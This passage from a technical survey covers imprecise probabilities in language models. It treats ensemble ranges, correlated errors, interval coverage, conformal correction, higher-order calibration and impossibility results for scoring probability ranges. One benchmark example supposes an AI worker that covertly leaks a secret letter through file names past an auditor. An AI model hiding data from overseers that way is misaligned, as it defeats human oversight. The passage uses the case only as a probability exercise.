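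Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, applied the idea to fiction, where there is no right answer. They collected 500 writing prompts with ten human stories each, then had four older open models write ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling settings. For each prompt, they measured how much the ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They treated these three scores as a point and called the convex hull of the 500 points a credal set. Its members are diversity scores rather than distributions over outcomes, so it doesn't give lower or upper probabilities.

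The sets still allow a comparison with people. The two base models' sets had on average about half the volume of the human set, while the sets from the two models trained to follow instructions had 1.7 times its volume. The best match to human variation scored 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of sampling setting accounted for 39 percent (Mistral 7B) to 72 percent (Gemma 2B) of the variation in a model's scores. Garces Arias and colleagues count that share as uncertainty due to the model's limitations, but a user could remove it by picking one setting.

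### The choice of predictors

A new predictor can lower the minimum or raise the maximum, but it can't do the reverse, so adding predictors never narrows a range. Suppose the available predictors' probabilities are spread evenly between 30 and 50 percent. The average width of a range built from *n* of them, chosen at random, is

20 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) points,

which is about 7 points for two predictors, 13 for five and 18 for twenty. The evidence about the event is the same throughout. Manchingal and colleagues accordingly warn against comparing results from different numbers of adapters. When they applied interval dominance to the first token of Llama's answers to practice questions, the share it answered fell from 39 percent with two adapters to 27 percent with five. They stopped at five because of the computing cost.

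The choice of predictors also matters, because the most extreme one sets the end of the range. A faulty predictor that gives every option but one a probability of 0 would pull almost every lower probability down to 0, whereas in an average of five it would have only a fifth of the weight. Something similar happened on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that each came with a relevant passage, when one adapter wrote its answers in lower case and the others capitalized theirs. Llama and Gemma each answered only about 1 percent of the questions, though their leading answers were right 86 and 83 percent of the time.

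Choosing the predictors is like choosing the initial credal set for a coin, where two honest agents could end up with ranges of 2 and 16 points after the same tosses. Manchingal and colleagues deliberately made their adapters different. They didn't train a comparison group of adapters that differed only in their random starting points, so it is unclear how much of the width of the range comes from the training recipes they picked.

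### Shared errors

Predictors can agree because they share a flaw, and then the range of their probabilities is narrow and wrong. The five adapters sit on one base model, so they inherit the errors from its original training, along with its other habits. For example, Gemma's adapters agreed on an answer to 97 percent of a set of harmful requests, against 38 percent of harmless ones. They agreed on refusing the harmful requests because safety training had made refusal the base model's natural reply to all of them.

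Training the predictors separately reduces overconfidence somewhat. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared two groups of predictors of a robot's movements. Predictors in the first group shared part of their network, and those in the second were trained independently. Independent training roughly halved the overconfidence, but ranges that should have contained 68 percent of outcomes still contained only 15 percent.

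Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. On questions with three wrong options, two models that err at random should pick the same wrong option a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement, up to 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or an architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem.

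Repeated runs of one model can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed results from 53 people who had each put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI models 50 times. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs on 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In an exploratory check, Ding also found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

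Disagreement between models can still be informative when they share many errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that stand in for survey respondents in different countries. The models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same for every country. That part cancels out when someone compares two countries, and disagreement was indeed a better sign of error in comparisons than in single estimates. Dropping the 20 percent of comparisons with the most disagreement reduced the share that were invalid from 64 to 55 percent, which is still a majority.

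A harder problem arises when predictors agree without making any error. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives essentially this example. The training data are all tosses of a fair coin, and the question is about another coin, which has either two heads or two tails. However much data they have seen, well-trained predictors all give heads a 50 percent chance. The range of their probabilities therefore has no width, even though a single toss of the second coin would reveal which kind it is.

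The even panel's five answers of 50 percent therefore don't show that the match is like a fair coin. The predictors may have evidence that the teams are evenly matched, or they may have no information about either team. Young proves that, under one common kind of training, disagreement falls to zero while this sort of uncertainty remains. Under another, where networks fit their training data exactly, disagreement depends on the scale the developer chooses for their random starting values.

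### Whose uncertainty the range describes

Each of the five adapters gives one precise distribution, so none of them has an imprecise belief in any obvious sense. In an appendix, Manchingal and colleagues say that disagreement among the adapters should count as "sensitivity to the chosen fits", not as a complete measure of what the model could still learn.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the meaning of disagreement between predictors depends on how someone plans to use them. If a developer will deploy one of the five predictors and doesn't know which is best, the disagreement is uncertainty about which model to trust. If the developer will deploy their average, there is no model to choose, and the disagreement becomes part of the spread of a single forecast.

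A range built from several predictors can't meet the first standard of honesty, that a report should match the model's own state, because it doesn't describe any one model's state. It can still be an honest joint report, like "30 to 50 percent" from someone who says they got the range from two newspapers. It would be misleading for an application to present the range as what the model believes.

A model's stated range might still match the disagreement among its variants or runs. Yang and colleagues collected both stated ranges and ranges from repeated runs for the same questions, but they checked each against outside measures, such as whether the answers were right, and didn't compare the two. Comparing their widths question by question would show whether a model that states a range of 30 to 50 also gives answers that vary by about 20 points across runs. If the widths were unrelated, at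 least one of the two methods would be measuring something other than the model's imprecision.

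## Checking ranges against outcomes

A model's stated ranges may match the spread of its repeated answers even when both are wrong, so the ranges also need to be checked against outcomes. These checks are much more informative for ranges of quantities than for ranges of probabilities. If a model says that a basketball game will end with 150 to 180 total points and the teams score 210, the range was wrong. But if it gives the home team a 30 to 50 percent chance of winning, neither a win nor a loss contradicts the range.

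### Coverage and the Winkler score

*Coverage* is the share of quantity ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90 percent ranges for 1,000 quantities, about 900 of those ranges should contain the true value. But a model can reach 100 percent coverage by giving extremely wide ranges, and it can reach exactly 90 percent by giving nine such ranges for every one that is sure to miss.

The *Winkler score*, named after the statistician Robert Winkler, is a penalty that counts both width and misses. For a range from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

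score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the range).

For a 90 percent range, α is 0.1, so each unit of a miss adds 20 to the score. If the true value is 7, a range of 2 to 5 has a width of 3 and misses by 2, so it scores 3 + 20 × 2 = 43. A range of 1 to 8 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 7. If the true value were 4, both ranges would contain it, and the narrower one would do better, with a score of 3 against 7.

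The factor of 20 makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but removes 20 times as much if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance that the truth lies above the range falls to 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a forecaster with a precise distribution expects to do best by reporting its 5th and 95th percentiles.

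### Frontier models in 2026

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90 percent ranges on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025.

No model's ranges contained the truth 90 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's did 79.1 percent of the time, Grok 4's 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4's 75.3 percent. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5 percent. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily explain the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.4, but not the shortfall from 90 percent. These models are no longer the most capable available. Newer generations did better than older ones from the same company, so the best current models may come closer to 90 percent.

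Some questions were probably easy. One published example asks for the number of confirmed deaths in the June 2025 Air India crash, which articles from that summer could largely answer. Models did worst on hard questions. Coverage was about 86 percent when they searched once and 65 percent when they searched five times, presumably because they searched more when the answer was hard to find. For most models, coverage was above 80 percent for answers between 1 and 10 and below 65 percent for answers over 100,000.

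Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model gave wider ranges when its estimate was further off. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they divide both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always estimates 100, with a range of 80 to 120. If the true value is 100, the relative width is 40 percent and the relative error is zero. If the true value is 50, the relative width is 80 percent and the relative error is 100 percent. The model would show the same upward trend even though its range never changes.

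What the request specifies affects how wide a model's ranges are. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90 percent target, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74 to 67 percent. In a separate comparison of 80, 90 and 95 percent targets, three models widened their ranges as the target rose, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further below the target.

Coverage was much lower when models had to estimate population statistics from memory. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Coverage was 42.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

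Part of this shortfall may come from the wording of the prompts. One of the published prompts asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in a report on a large survey usually means a sampling error of a few points. A model could have imitated such a report and given a similarly narrow range, instead of describing its own uncertainty about the figure.

Even when AI systems have data to work from, their ranges can contain the true value much less often than they should. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on causal questions in data science. Twelve models gave 2,231 nominal 95 percent ranges, of which 39 percent contained the true value. Coverage was 56 percent on a realistic exam and 37 percent on a harder one, and calibrating ranges was every model's weakest skill.

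More reasoning has mixed effects on coverage. In a version of the news test without search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 percent at low effort to 73 percent at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76 and 78 percent. Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently raise coverage across their models.

### Why a higher target may not help

An earlier test shows more clearly what happens when someone asks for more certainty. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from a school science competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, in this case 13, which means about ten trillion pennies.

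The main models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now old. On 500 test questions, their 99 percent ranges contained the true answer about 65 percent of the time on average, and coverage changed little as the target rose. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results alongside a prediction explained below.

| Target | Coverage of stated ranges | Prediction from truncation | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
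|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

Ranges that are too narrow by a constant factor would not produce this pattern. If a model's errors followed a bell curve and its ranges were half as wide as needed, coverage would rise from 59 percent at the 90 percent target to 80 percent at the 99 percent target.

Epstein and colleagues propose that the model has a full distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time. Suppose the slice holds 65 percent of the probability and starts at a random point. When asked for a 99 percent range, the model gives 99 percent of the slice, which is 0.99 × 65 = 64 percent of the full distribution. A 90 percent range covers only 59 percent, and no range can cover more than 65 percent.

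Ranges built from the token probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to different whole-number answers contained the true value far more often than the ranges it stated. Its stated ranges therefore left out answers to which it gave some probability. But at the 90 percent target, the ranges built from token probabilities had a worse Winkler score, 33.3 against 27.9, because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses.

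Other explanations also fit the coverage figures. The model may give nearly the same range regardless of the target. Or it may be well calibrated on 65 percent of the questions and far off on the rest, for example because it misreads the units, which would produce the same coverage as truncation. Repeating each question could help distinguish these explanations. If the model draws a new slice each time, its ranges should shift between runs, and Epstein and colleagues prove that the full distribution's percentiles can then be recovered from enough repeated ranges. If the ranges barely move, the model is not drawing new slices at random.

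### Conformal correction

Researchers can repair coverage without knowing why it is low. In *conformal prediction*, they use questions with known answers to measure how far a model's ranges tend to miss, then widen its new ranges accordingly. Epstein and colleagues did this with 500 further questions:

1. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the range, counting it as negative if the truth is inside.
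2. Sort these distances. For a 99 percent target, take the 496th smallest of the 500.
3. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

If the new questions are like the old ones, the widened ranges contain the truth at least 99 percent of the time on average. The correction brought coverage close to the target and cut the average Winkler score at the 99 percent target by 59 percent.

However, this coverage is weak evidence of what the model believes. The method would also achieve 99 percent coverage for a model that answered "5 to 5" to every question, because it would apply a larger correction for the larger misses. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. For example, if easy and hard questions are equally common, ranges can have 90 percent coverage overall while containing the truth on all the easy questions but only 80 percent of the hard ones.

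Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width, which keeps more of the information about which answers the model is less certain of. They multiplied the original width by a factor, typically 2 to 5, and extended the new range by that amount on each side of the model's best estimate. They describe this as expanding the ranges two to five times, but their formula makes the ranges four to ten times as wide.

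The correction also needs enough labeled questions. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject area, but their formula needs at least 19 to guarantee 95 percent coverage with a finite range. They had at most about 30 per group, so few that the worst miss determines the correction.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a probe on a model's activations to predict the spread of the model's own sampled answers, and measures coverage against those samples instead of the truth. The probe's ranges can therefore describe the model's output accurately and still miss the true value. This differs from conformal methods, whose ranges can contain the true value without describing anything in the model.

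### Probability ranges and groups of events

A single outcome can refute a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, but not a range such as "30 to 50 percent", so researchers have to check such ranges against groups of events. If a model gives a home win a probability of 30 to 50 percent in each of 100 matches, the home team should win between 30 and 50 percent of them, allowing for chance. That allowance is larger for smaller groups. With a true rate of 40 percent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 matches and 11 for 20.

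Manchingal and colleagues ran this kind of check on the ranges they built from five adapters. They sorted multiple-choice answers into 30 bins by confidence. Without any correction, the range contained the observed share of right answers in 24 of the bins. Most of the misses were in the most confident bins, where the adapters' agreement was slightly overstated.

But vacuous reports would have passed in all 30 bins, so the count of 24 means little without knowing how wide the ranges were. Adding adapters would tend to raise the count, since more adapters can only widen a range. A fairer test would take the average of the same five adapters, add a fixed margin on each side to make the new ranges as wide overall as the original ones, and count the bins in which they passed.

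The check can also pass when every range is wrong. Suppose a model gives the home team a 30 to 50 percent chance of winning each match in a group, but the true chance is 10 percent in half the matches and 70 percent in the other half. Home teams will win about 40 percent of the matches, which is inside the range, although the range does not contain the true chance for any match.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented cases whose exact probabilities can be calculated. In one, an AI worker holds a secret letter. Half the time it leaks the letter by writing it at a fixed place in a file name, and otherwise the letter in that place is random. An auditor who knows that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h finds an h there. A leaked letter is certain to be one of those eight, while a random letter has an 8/26 chance, so the probability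 of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76.5 percent.

In a case like this, the range "60 to 80 percent" is right and "20 to 40 percent" is wrong, and no grouping is needed. Dai and colleagues asked 16 models only for single probabilities, but the same cases could test ranges.

The models are not told the rule that generates the cases and have to learn it from examples with known outcomes. A model could therefore reasonably start with wide ranges and narrow them as it sees more examples, but narrowing them would be a mistake if it was not learning the rule. On invented peer-review decisions, the average divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities from the true ones rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50. If its ranges had narrowed at the same time, the model would have looked more certain as it became less accurate.

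The true probabilities of real events are unknown. For sports, betting odds just before the start are a possible substitute, because they reflect much more information than a model may have had. If a model's ranges usually contained the probability implied by those odds, users would have some reason to trust the ranges, though this would only measure the model's agreement with the market, which can be wrong.

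### Why single outcomes cannot reveal a second-order distribution

A second-order distribution is more detailed than a range, and single outcomes are even less useful for checking it. Suppose an experimenter has two large bags of coins. The coins' chances of heads follow Beta(1,1) in one bag, the evenly spread distribution for the untossed coin, and Beta(50,50) in the other, the clustered distribution for the coin with a long record. If the experimenter tosses each coin once, about half the coins from either bag will land heads, no matter how many there are.

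Two tosses of each coin separate these bags, and also a third that holds equal numbers of the two kinds of trick coin.

| Coins in the bag | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, Beta(50,50) | 25.2% | 49.5% | 25.2% |
| Evenly spread, Beta(1,1) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Trick coins, 10 or 90 percent | 41.0% | 18.0% | 41.0% |

Two tosses still don't reveal the whole distribution. Trick coins with a 21 or 79 percent chance of heads would give the same chance of each result as the evenly spread coins over two or three tosses. They first differ at four tosses, where the chance of four heads is 19.4 percent for the trick coins and 20.0 percent for the evenly spread ones.

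This causes trouble for machine-learning methods that train a model to output a second-order distribution from data with one outcome per case. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined methods that average an ordinary penalty over the reported distribution. With the Brier score, the average penalty for reporting Beta(1,1) is 1/3 whichever way the coin lands, while the penalty for reporting a chance of exactly 50 percent is only 1/4. A model trained this way learns to report full certainty about the probability, however few tosses it has data on.

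Some methods add a second penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. This stops the model from reporting certainty, but the width of the distribution it reports then depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty.

In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any penalty based on single outcomes could do better. For a yes-or-no event, a short argument shows that none can single out the honest report. Let *p*\* be the overall probability that the agent's second-order distribution implies. Whatever the agent reports, its expected penalty is

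*p*\* × (penalty if the event happens) + (1 − *p*\*) × (penalty if it does not).

The agent's distribution affects its expected penalty only through the mean, *p*\*. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, so an agent who holds one expects the same penalty from any given report as an agent who holds the other, and no rule can make a different report uniquely best for each of them.

Bengs and colleagues go further, arguing that under certain conditions no rule can make the honest report even tie for best. They acknowledge that these conditions do not cover every rule, but even where the conditions hold, the claim seems too strong for yes-or-no events. A rule that gives a Brier score to the mean of the reported distribution and ignores everything else appears to meet one set of their conditions. Under that rule, the honest report ties for best with every other report that has the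 same mean, so the agent has no reason either to lie about the spread or to reveal it.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of second-order data. Outcomes are drawn from a probability, so they can be used to estimate it. Estimating a second-order distribution the same way would require a sample of probabilities, but each case has only one fixed probability, which nobody observes. They conclude that learning a second-order distribution requires a prior, and that the prior will affect the model's stated uncertainty.

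### Repeated labels

Ranges are easier to check when each case has several independent outcomes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a group of X-rays a 50 percent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly on each. Or half the scans might clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these possibilities, but if two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on half the scans if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

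*Higher-order calibration* is a stronger standard than ordinary calibration. A model meets it if, among all the cases to which it gives the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. The right report puts all its weight on 50 percent for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0 and half on 100 percent for the clear ones.

Researchers can test an approximation to this standard with *k* labels per case. The labels determine the first *k* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*k*. For yes-or-no questions, the remaining error is in theory at most 50/√*k* percentage points, which is 35 points for two labels, 10 for 25 and 5 for 100. Dai and colleagues also found a gap in practice when they compared such estimates with known probabilities. With few labels per case, a model could predict the pattern of labels well and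 still be far from the true distribution of probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

Repeated labels also allow a version of coverage for probability ranges. Ahdritz and colleagues show how to build a range that contains the true probability for at least a chosen share of the cases in a group, such as 90 percent. With two labels per case, the 90 percent range extends on either side of the mean by the standard deviation divided by √0.1. For the coins clustered around 50 percent, the range is 34 to 66 percent. For the evenly spread coins, it is 0 to 100 percent, so two tosses per coin are too few for this method to justify a narrower range.

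The researchers tried higher-order calibration on 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. They used half the photographs to calibrate an image classifier and half to test it. Its estimates of the photographs' ambiguity became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and kept improving well beyond two labels. However, these labels measure how people classify a photograph, which is not quite the same as what it shows. If a third of people mistake a blurry cat for a dog, that does not mean there is a one-third chance that the animal is a dog.

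Many important events happen only once and so provide only one label. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, and tomorrow's match is another. Asking a language model about the match 50 times does not provide more labels, because the answers are only samples of the model's output.

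## Scoring rules and the incentive to report a range truthfully

Developers can train a model on the scores researchers use to check it, so a score is also an incentive. The Brier score gives a forecaster with a precise belief a reason to report it truthfully, and the Winkler score does the same for a forecaster reporting a range for an unknown quantity. No ordinary score can do this for a range of probabilities for a yes-or-no event.

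### Two penalties for every report

When a forecaster predicts whether the home team will win in a sport without draws, a scoring rule has to set two penalties for any report, *x* if the home team wins and *y* if it loses. Under the Brier score, a point report *r* gets *x* = (1 − *r*)² and *y* = *r*². Plotted with *x* and *y* as the axes, the point reports trace a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends toward the origin and satisfies √*x* + √*y* = 1.

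A range such as "30 to 70" also gets a pair of penalties. Suppose that neither is negative.

- If the pair lies on or above the curve, √*x* + √*y* is at least 1. The point report *r* = 1 − √*x* then costs exactly *x* after a win and no more than *y* after a loss. (If *x* is above 1, the report 0 costs less after a win and no more after a loss.) The forecaster gives up nothing by replacing the range with that number.
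- If the pair lies below the curve, √*y* is smaller than 1 − √*x*. For any *r* between those two values, *r*² is larger than *y* and (1 − *r*)² is larger than *x*. The range therefore costs less than *r* whatever happens, and a forecaster whose precise belief is *r* does better by falsely reporting the range.

The table applies this to "30 to 70" under five possible rules. A point report of 50 receives a penalty of 0.25 whichever team wins. The "better end" is the end of the range that turns out closer to the truth.

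| Penalty for "30 to 70" | Size, whichever team wins | Compared with "50" |
|---|---|---|
| The worse end's Brier penalty | 0.49 | Higher |
| The average of the two ends' penalties | 0.29 | Higher |
| The midpoint's penalty | 0.25 | Equal |
| 70 percent of the better end's penalty plus 30 percent of the worse end's | 0.21 | Lower |
| The better end's penalty | 0.09 | Lower |

Under the first two rules, even a forecaster with no idea which probability applies can see that "50" is the better report. The midpoint rule gives forecasters no incentive either to misstate the width of their range or to reveal it. Under the last rule, any forecaster with a precise belief between 10 and 90 percent would prefer to report "30 to 70", and would do better still with "0 to 100", because one end of that range always matches the outcome.

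### Three impossibility results

The difficulty extends beyond the Brier score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a generalized Brier score with separate forecasts for the lower and upper probability. In a 2012 version of the paper, they proved that no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can be real-valued (the score is a single number), continuous (similar reports get similar scores) and strictly proper (the honest report is better than any other) all at once. Konek (2023) summarizes this result in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*.

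The two ends of a range can vary separately, so the set of ranges is two-dimensional. Each report has a pair of penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If no report is to beat another whatever happens, these pairs must all lie on one falling curve, where the first penalty determines the second. A continuous rule can't map a two-dimensional set onto a curve without giving some different ranges the same pair, and a forecaster then has no reason to prefer the honest one.

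Seidenfeld and colleagues replaced the single numerical score with a lexicographic rule, which compares reports on one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. This rule is strictly proper for the probability range of a single event. But as Konek points out, standard software trains neural networks by calculating how a small change in the output would change the score, so the score must be a single, differentiable number.

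Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, extend the result to theories that judge beliefs by their accuracy. They show that six assumptions contradict one another.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief can be a set of probabilities |
| Quantifiability | A number measures how inaccurate a belief is |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief and on what happens |
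| Continuity | Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | If a belief is rational, so is any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens |
| Strict immodesty | A rational person regards no belief but their own as rational |

Weakening continuity does not help much, because the measure would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties, for instance for the vacuous report, does not help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop strict immodesty and require only that rational people regard their own belief as one of the rational ones. They add plausible conditions, such as that a belief can't become more accurate by expanding to include probabilities further from the truth. Together, these requirements imply that a range must get exactly the same score as some single number inside it.

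That outcome is acceptable for a theory of rational belief, but it defeats the purpose of elicitation. If "0 to 100" gets the same score as 50, a forecaster can report either without affecting their score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler make this point about the midpoint rule, which they call useless to an experimenter.

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter proof, about a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5 and 95 percent. The proof assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that it changes continuously for precise beliefs, and that no probability or set of probabilities is beaten by another. One belief beats another if it is more accurate for one outcome and at least as accurate for the other outcome. Suppose the range has an accuracy of 0.8 if the coin lands heads. Some precise belief must also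 have an accuracy of 0.8 for heads, because the accuracy of precise beliefs takes every value from 0 to 1. If the two differed in accuracy for tails, one would beat the other, which contradicts the assumption that no belief is beaten. So the range and the precise belief are equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Schoenfield's second argument answers, for ranges centered on 50 percent, the objection that the accuracy of an imprecise belief should itself be imprecise. The range "5 to 95" and the precise belief "50" both treat heads and tails alike. Suppose accuracy depends only on how confident a person is in what turns out true and in what turns out false. Then if either belief were more accurate when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and so would beat the other either way. "50" is therefore never less accurate than the range.

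Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do not take this as a case against imprecise belief. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while another person believes it only because he thinks every president of that century did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the evidence behind them is very different. On this view, a range describes the quality of the evidence, so it's no surprise that a score based on a single outcome can't detect whether someone reported the range honestly.

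### Rules that fit an attitude to error

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, accepts the impossibility results but thinks they do little harm. A wide range is good at avoiding error, and a narrow one is good at pinning down the truth. A rule has to say how much each of these matters:

penalty = *k* × (better end's penalty) + (1 − *k*) × (worse end's penalty)

The higher *k* is, the more the score rewards keeping an accurate number in the range over keeping inaccurate numbers out. When *k* is 0.5 or less, the only unbeaten reports are single numbers. When *k* is 0.7, they are ranges such as "20 to 58", "30 to 70" and "40 to 78", and any single number short of certainty loses to some range. Each range corresponds to exactly one value of *k*, so two people with the same evidence may properly give ranges of different widths if they put different weight on avoiding error.

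This account coherently explains why someone might prefer a range, but it is a poor way to elicit what the evidence leaves open. Suppose *k* is 0.7 and each end of the range gets a Brier penalty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair expects a penalty of 0.25 for "50" and 0.21 for "30 to 70". Someone whose honest range for the unknown match is 15 to 85 also does best with "30 to 70" if they judge each report by its worst expected penalty, so the rule produces the same report for the coin and the match.

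Konek's answer is to tailor the rule to the forecaster, which he notes is necessary even for the Brier score. He describes someone who has £3 and values each extra pound less than the one before. If this person holds probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent for three outcomes and pays Brier penalties in money, they do best by reporting about 14, 24 and 62 percent. An experimenter can correct for this after measuring the person's attitude to money with other bets. Tailoring *k* is harder. Eliciting "40 to 60" would require a *k* of 0.6, and eliciting "15 to 85" would require 0.85, so the experimenter would need to know the width of the range before asking for it. The method works only if one value of *k* fits all of a person's ranges.

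*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that only some measures of accuracy favor ranges, and only when combined with certain rules for choosing between imprecise options.

### Scoring by the worst case

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that a range can be scored only relative to a decision and a model of where the data come from. In their scheme, a decision-maker finds each action's worst expected loss over the probabilities in the range and chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. The forecaster's penalty is the loss from that action. The data may come from several probabilities, like tosses of coins with different biases, and a forecast's overall score is its worst expected penalty over all of them.

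Suppose that home teams' chances of winning vary unpredictably between 30 and 70 percent. Reporting "30 to 70" then never does worse than any other fixed report, but it may do no better. If the decision-maker must name a single probability and is scored by the Brier penalty, "30 to 70" and "50" both lead them to name 50 percent, with a worst-case expected penalty of 0.25.

For other decisions, the range does strictly better than a point report. Suppose the decision-maker loses 1 by backing the losing team, nothing by backing the winner, and 0.6 by staying out. Given "30 to 70", the worst expected loss from backing either team is 0.7, so the decision-maker stays out. A point report can't lead to that choice, because at any single probability one of the teams has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. The decision-maker would therefore back a team, with a worst expected loss of 0.7 over the range.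 But this advantage depends on the available actions. A decision-maker who could choose a team by tossing a fair coin would have an expected loss of 0.5 whichever team won, and so would not need to stay out.

Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that for every false report there is some decision for which the true set does strictly better. A forecaster whose users face different decisions therefore has a reason to report the whole set. For a single known decision, a precise forecast is often just as good as the set. It may even be the best forecast and still understate the losses the decision-maker will suffer.

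### Hiding the rule until after the report

Singh and colleagues begin with their own impossibility result. They first require an honest report to do at least as well as any other report at every probability in the forecaster's range. If the forecaster's range is 0 to 100, the honest report is the vacuous one, so its expected penalty can't exceed that of "50" at any probability. If the forecaster believes exactly 50 percent, "50" must do at least as well as the vacuous report, so the two have equal expected penalties at 50 percent. A report's expected penalty is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, where *x* is the penalty if the event happens and *y* is the penalty if it doesn't, so it is a straight line in *p*. Two straight lines that meet in the middle, with one never above the other, are the same line, so the two reports get identical penalties. The full theorem is that only a rule that gives every report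 the same score can meet the requirement.

They think the problem is that the forecaster can't choose a report, because different probabilities in the range favor different reports. They propose that the decision-maker who will use the forecast tell the forecaster how they will resolve the range. Announcing one fixed method isn't enough. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, for example, then "50", "40 to 60" and "30 to 70" all lead to the same action and the same payment.

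So the decision-maker keeps the final choice of method secret:

1. The decision-maker announces several ways of weighting the two ends of the range, and the probability of using each.
2. The forecaster reports a range.
3. The decision-maker draws one of the weightings at random, uses it to turn the range into a single probability, and takes the best action for that probability.
4. When the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's payoff.

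A simplified case shows how this can reward honesty. The decision-maker will act on the lower or upper end of the reported range with equal chance, and the payoff is a Brier penalty. The forecaster's honest range is 30 to 70 percent. The forecaster judges the result using 30 percent when the decision-maker acts on the lower end, and 70 percent when the decision-maker acts on the upper end.

| Report | Expected penalty, lower end drawn | Expected penalty, upper end drawn |
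|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each draw works like an ordinary Brier score for one end of the range, so the honest report is better than any other. For the general result, Singh and colleagues require that every weighting have some chance of being drawn and that every probability have a single best action. Different probabilities must also have different best actions. Someone who only decides whether to take an umbrella, and would take one at any chance of rain above 50 percent, would make the same choice for "60 to 80" as for "65 to 85".

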